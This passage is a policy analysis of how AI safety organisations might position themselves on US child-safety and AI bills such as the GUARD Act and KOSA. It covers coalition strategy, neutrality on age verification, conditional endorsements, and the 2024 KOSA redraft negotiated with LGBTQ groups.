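The Alliance for Secure AI has gone furthest towards the child-safety camp, but it has kept some ties with civil-liberties groups. It supports the GUARD Act alongside conservative groups such as Heritage Action and the Family Research Council. It also signed a letter against preemption with Fight for the Future, and its sister organisation, Alliance for Secure AI Action, issued a statement for a campaign against the KIDS Act. The Tech Oversight Project (2026) published that statement with one from Demand Progress and a letter from more than 120 civil society organisations.

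The Tech Oversight Project is a better example of full commitment, though it isn't an AI safety group. It endorsed the GUARD Act on the day of the committee vote (Tech Oversight Project, 2026) and supports the Senate's version of KOSA. It has also fought preemption throughout. An organisation can therefore support the main child-safety bills and still defend state AI laws, as long as it accepts that EFF will oppose it on those bills.

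But the child-safety coalition doesn't always have a single position. Its members split over the KIDS Act, for example, and Fairplay deferred to ParentsSOS, the parents' network it had co-founded. An AI safety group that had promised to follow the coalition would have had to choose which members to follow. This strategy would also fail if the coalition accepted a deal that protected state child-safety laws but gave up state laws on catastrophic risk.

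A group that commits fully to one camp might also lose the support of some legislators. Fight for the Future reported that Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat known for his work on children's privacy, criticised KOSA after the committee approved it in August 2026. It also said he was one of the only Democratic senators to raise such concerns, so the loss is probably small for now.

### Staying neutral on age checks

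No AI safety group appears to have publicly declared itself neutral on age checks. A group could do so by saying, for example, that it supports a bill's testing requirements but takes no position on how companies should learn a user's age.

Encode and ARI said nothing about age checks when they endorsed the CHATBOT Act. The Senate Commerce Committee published a statement from each supporter, so either group could have included reservations. Encode's statement is two sentences long and says that parents "deserve real tools". Senator Hawley's office listed only the names of the GUARD Act's supporters, so a supporter with doubts about age verification looks the same as one that demanded it. EFF can't tell from either list whether an organisation approves of age checks or doesn't care about them.

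A group can credibly stay neutral on age checks when they are a small part of a bill, but not when the bill depends on them, as the GUARD Act does. It can't very well endorse a ban on AI companions for minors and claim to have no view on how the ban is enforced. Staying neutral would also be difficult if an age-check mandate covered ordinary AI assistants. Civil-liberties groups that had helped fight preemption would expect help in return, and they would probably treat silence as a refusal.

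### Endorsing bills on privacy conditions

No AI safety group appears to have made its support for a child-safety bill depend on published privacy conditions. The nearest example is a request by Fairplay and seven other organisations for changes to the GUARD Act. They set out aims but proposed no wording, so it would have been hard to tell when Hawley, the bill's sponsor, had met those aims. A sponsor has little reason to meet a group's conditions unless he needs its support, and Hawley won a unanimous committee vote without these organisations.

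EPIC has partly avoided this problem by helping to write a bill that Vermont legislator Monique Priestley then introduced. The endorsers liked different parts of it. According to EPIC, NCOSE's Dani Pinter praised the regular reminders that a chatbot isn't human, while Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the liability rules. The privacy limits were in the text from the beginning, so anyone who wanted the rest of the bill had to accept them too. Encode also drafts legislation and could try the same approach.

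EPIC tends to support child-safety laws that regulate data and product design. EPIC (2024) testified in favour of Vermont's Age-Appropriate Design Code, and posts collected by Feedbagel show that it applauded a similar bill in New Jersey. It also commended California's proposed age-assurance rules for protecting users' privacy and speech. But it opposed an earlier version of the STOP CSAM Act, and the sponsors' lists of supporters for the GUARD Act and the CHATBOT Act do not include it.

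EPIC has been as consistent on preemption as any of the AI safety groups. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would implicitly override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's AI Act. EPIC replied that the commission had no authority to preempt state law, Broadband Breakfast reported.

Conditional support fails if legislators remove a safeguard after a group has endorsed the bill, as they did with an encryption clause before the House passed the KIDS Act. It also can't satisfy every civil-liberties group, because a condition that satisfies EPIC may not change EFF's position.

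### The 2024 revision of KOSA

The Kids Online Safety Act is the best precedent for redrafting a child-safety bill to satisfy its critics. The version Blumenthal and Blackburn introduced in 2022 would have let state attorneys general enforce its duty of care. LGBTQ groups feared that an attorney general in a conservative state would sue platforms for showing teenagers material about gender identity.

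They had grounds for concern. The 19th (2024), a news organisation that covers gender and politics, reported that the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, openly said it intended to use bills like KOSA to restrict transgender content online. More than 100 organisations, including at least 31 LGBTQ groups, signed a letter opposing KOSA.

Blumenthal then met with a coalition of national LGBTQ organisations, and The 19th attributed some of the main changes in the 2023 and 2024 drafts to those meetings. CT Mirror (2024) reported that Fight for the Future did not take part in the discussions. The table shows what changed between 2022 and February 2024.

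| Subject | Earlier wording | Wording by February 2024 | Fear it addressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The duty of care | Prevent harm through "the design and operation" of the product | "Exercise reasonable care" in creating and implementing "any design feature" | Platforms would remove lawful posts |
| Who enforces the duty | The FTC and state attorneys general | The FTC alone | State officials would target LGBTQ material |
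| Mental health | Any disorder in the standard psychiatric manual | Specific conditions | The manual includes gender dysphoria |
| Drugs | "Illegal drugs" | "Narcotics" | States that ban puberty blockers could treat them as illegal drugs |
| Grooming | Mentioned | Removed | Opponents of gay and transgender people use the word as an insult |

The draft of 15 February 2024 introduced the new duty of care and the limit on who could enforce it. It defined a design feature as anything that encourages minors to use a platform more, such as endless scrolling, notifications or personalised recommendations. It also let states keep stronger protections than the federal ones. Ted Cruz, who had asked for clarity about state laws, became a co-sponsor.

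The same day, seven national groups, including the Human Rights Campaign, GLAAD and the Trevor Project, wrote to Blumenthal that they would "not oppose its passage" if this draft moved forward, though they did not endorse it. By then 62 senators were sponsoring the bill, enough to overcome a filibuster.

More than 20 other LGBTQ groups remained opposed, many of them in states whose legislatures were restricting transgender people's rights. Nicole McAfee of Freedom Oklahoma told The 19th that the national organisations had considered the bill's national effect but hadn't thought enough about states like Oklahoma.

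Fight for the Future welcomed some of the changes but wanted the duty limited to "content-neutral" design choices. Suppose an app recommends one video about depression after another to a 15-year-old. The recommendation system counts as a design feature, but whether it harms her depends largely on the videos' content. Evan Greer, the group's director, said in a statement quoted by Axios (2024) that the new wording did not solve this problem.

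EFF similarly argued that lawmakers were really trying to regulate content, since they would hardly object to an endless scroll of maths problems. Attorneys general could also still enforce other parts of KOSA. EFF expected a hostile official to use those parts instead of the duty of care, by complaining that notifications or recommendations had brought LGBTQ material to minors. It also thought the only safe way for platforms to comply was to restrict access by age. The ACLU also remained opposed.

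The redraft therefore persuaded organisations that feared a particular misuse of the law, because the sponsors could remove the words and powers that would have made that misuse easy. It could not persuade groups that objected to age checks or to liability for recommending lawful material.

Some of the persuasion was also temporary. According to EDUCAUSE Review's *Senate Reintroduces Kids Online Safety Act*, the Senate passed KOSA as part of a package by 91 votes to 3, but the House did not pass it. The sponsors revised the bill again in December 2024, working with the social network X. In *Blackburn, Blumenthal Statement on New ‘X’ Negotiated KOSA Text*, they predicted that the changes would end the "false narrative" that officials could use the bill for censorship. The version they introduced in May 2025 barred the government from enforcing the duty of care on the basis of protected speech.

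GLAAD moved from neutrality to opposition because of the FTC's new leadership, according to Brookings' *Children's online safety laws are failing LGBTQ+ youth* (2025). The 2024 draft had protected platforms from hostile state officials by leaving enforcement of the duty of care to the FTC, but this did little to reassure people who no longer trusted the FTC.

*KOSA Is Back. Civil Rights Groups Should Help Refine It* (2025), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, urged civil rights groups to improve the bill instead of fighting it. The national LGBTQ groups had shown that this could work, since their meetings with Blumenthal changed the bill's text. But the changes they negotiated could not determine who would run the FTC after the next election.

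### Why the narrower GUARD Act didn't satisfy EFF

EFF thought Hawley's narrower GUARD Act was an improvement but stayed opposed, mainly because its age checks were still tied to users' identities. KOSA's sponsors had removed the state enforcement power that worried the seven national groups, whereas Hawley kept the age check and only reduced the number of people who would face it. To satisfy EFF, he would have had to remove the check, which would have left companies with no reliable way to enforce the ban on AI companions for minors, the bill's main purpose.

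EPIC might be easier to persuade if the sponsors required companies to offer a method that doesn't reveal the user's identity. An AI safety group could make its support conditional on the same requirement. It would be wise to tie its endorsement to a dated draft, as the seven LGBTQ groups did with their promise not to oppose KOSA, so that it could withdraw if the sponsors later changed the text.
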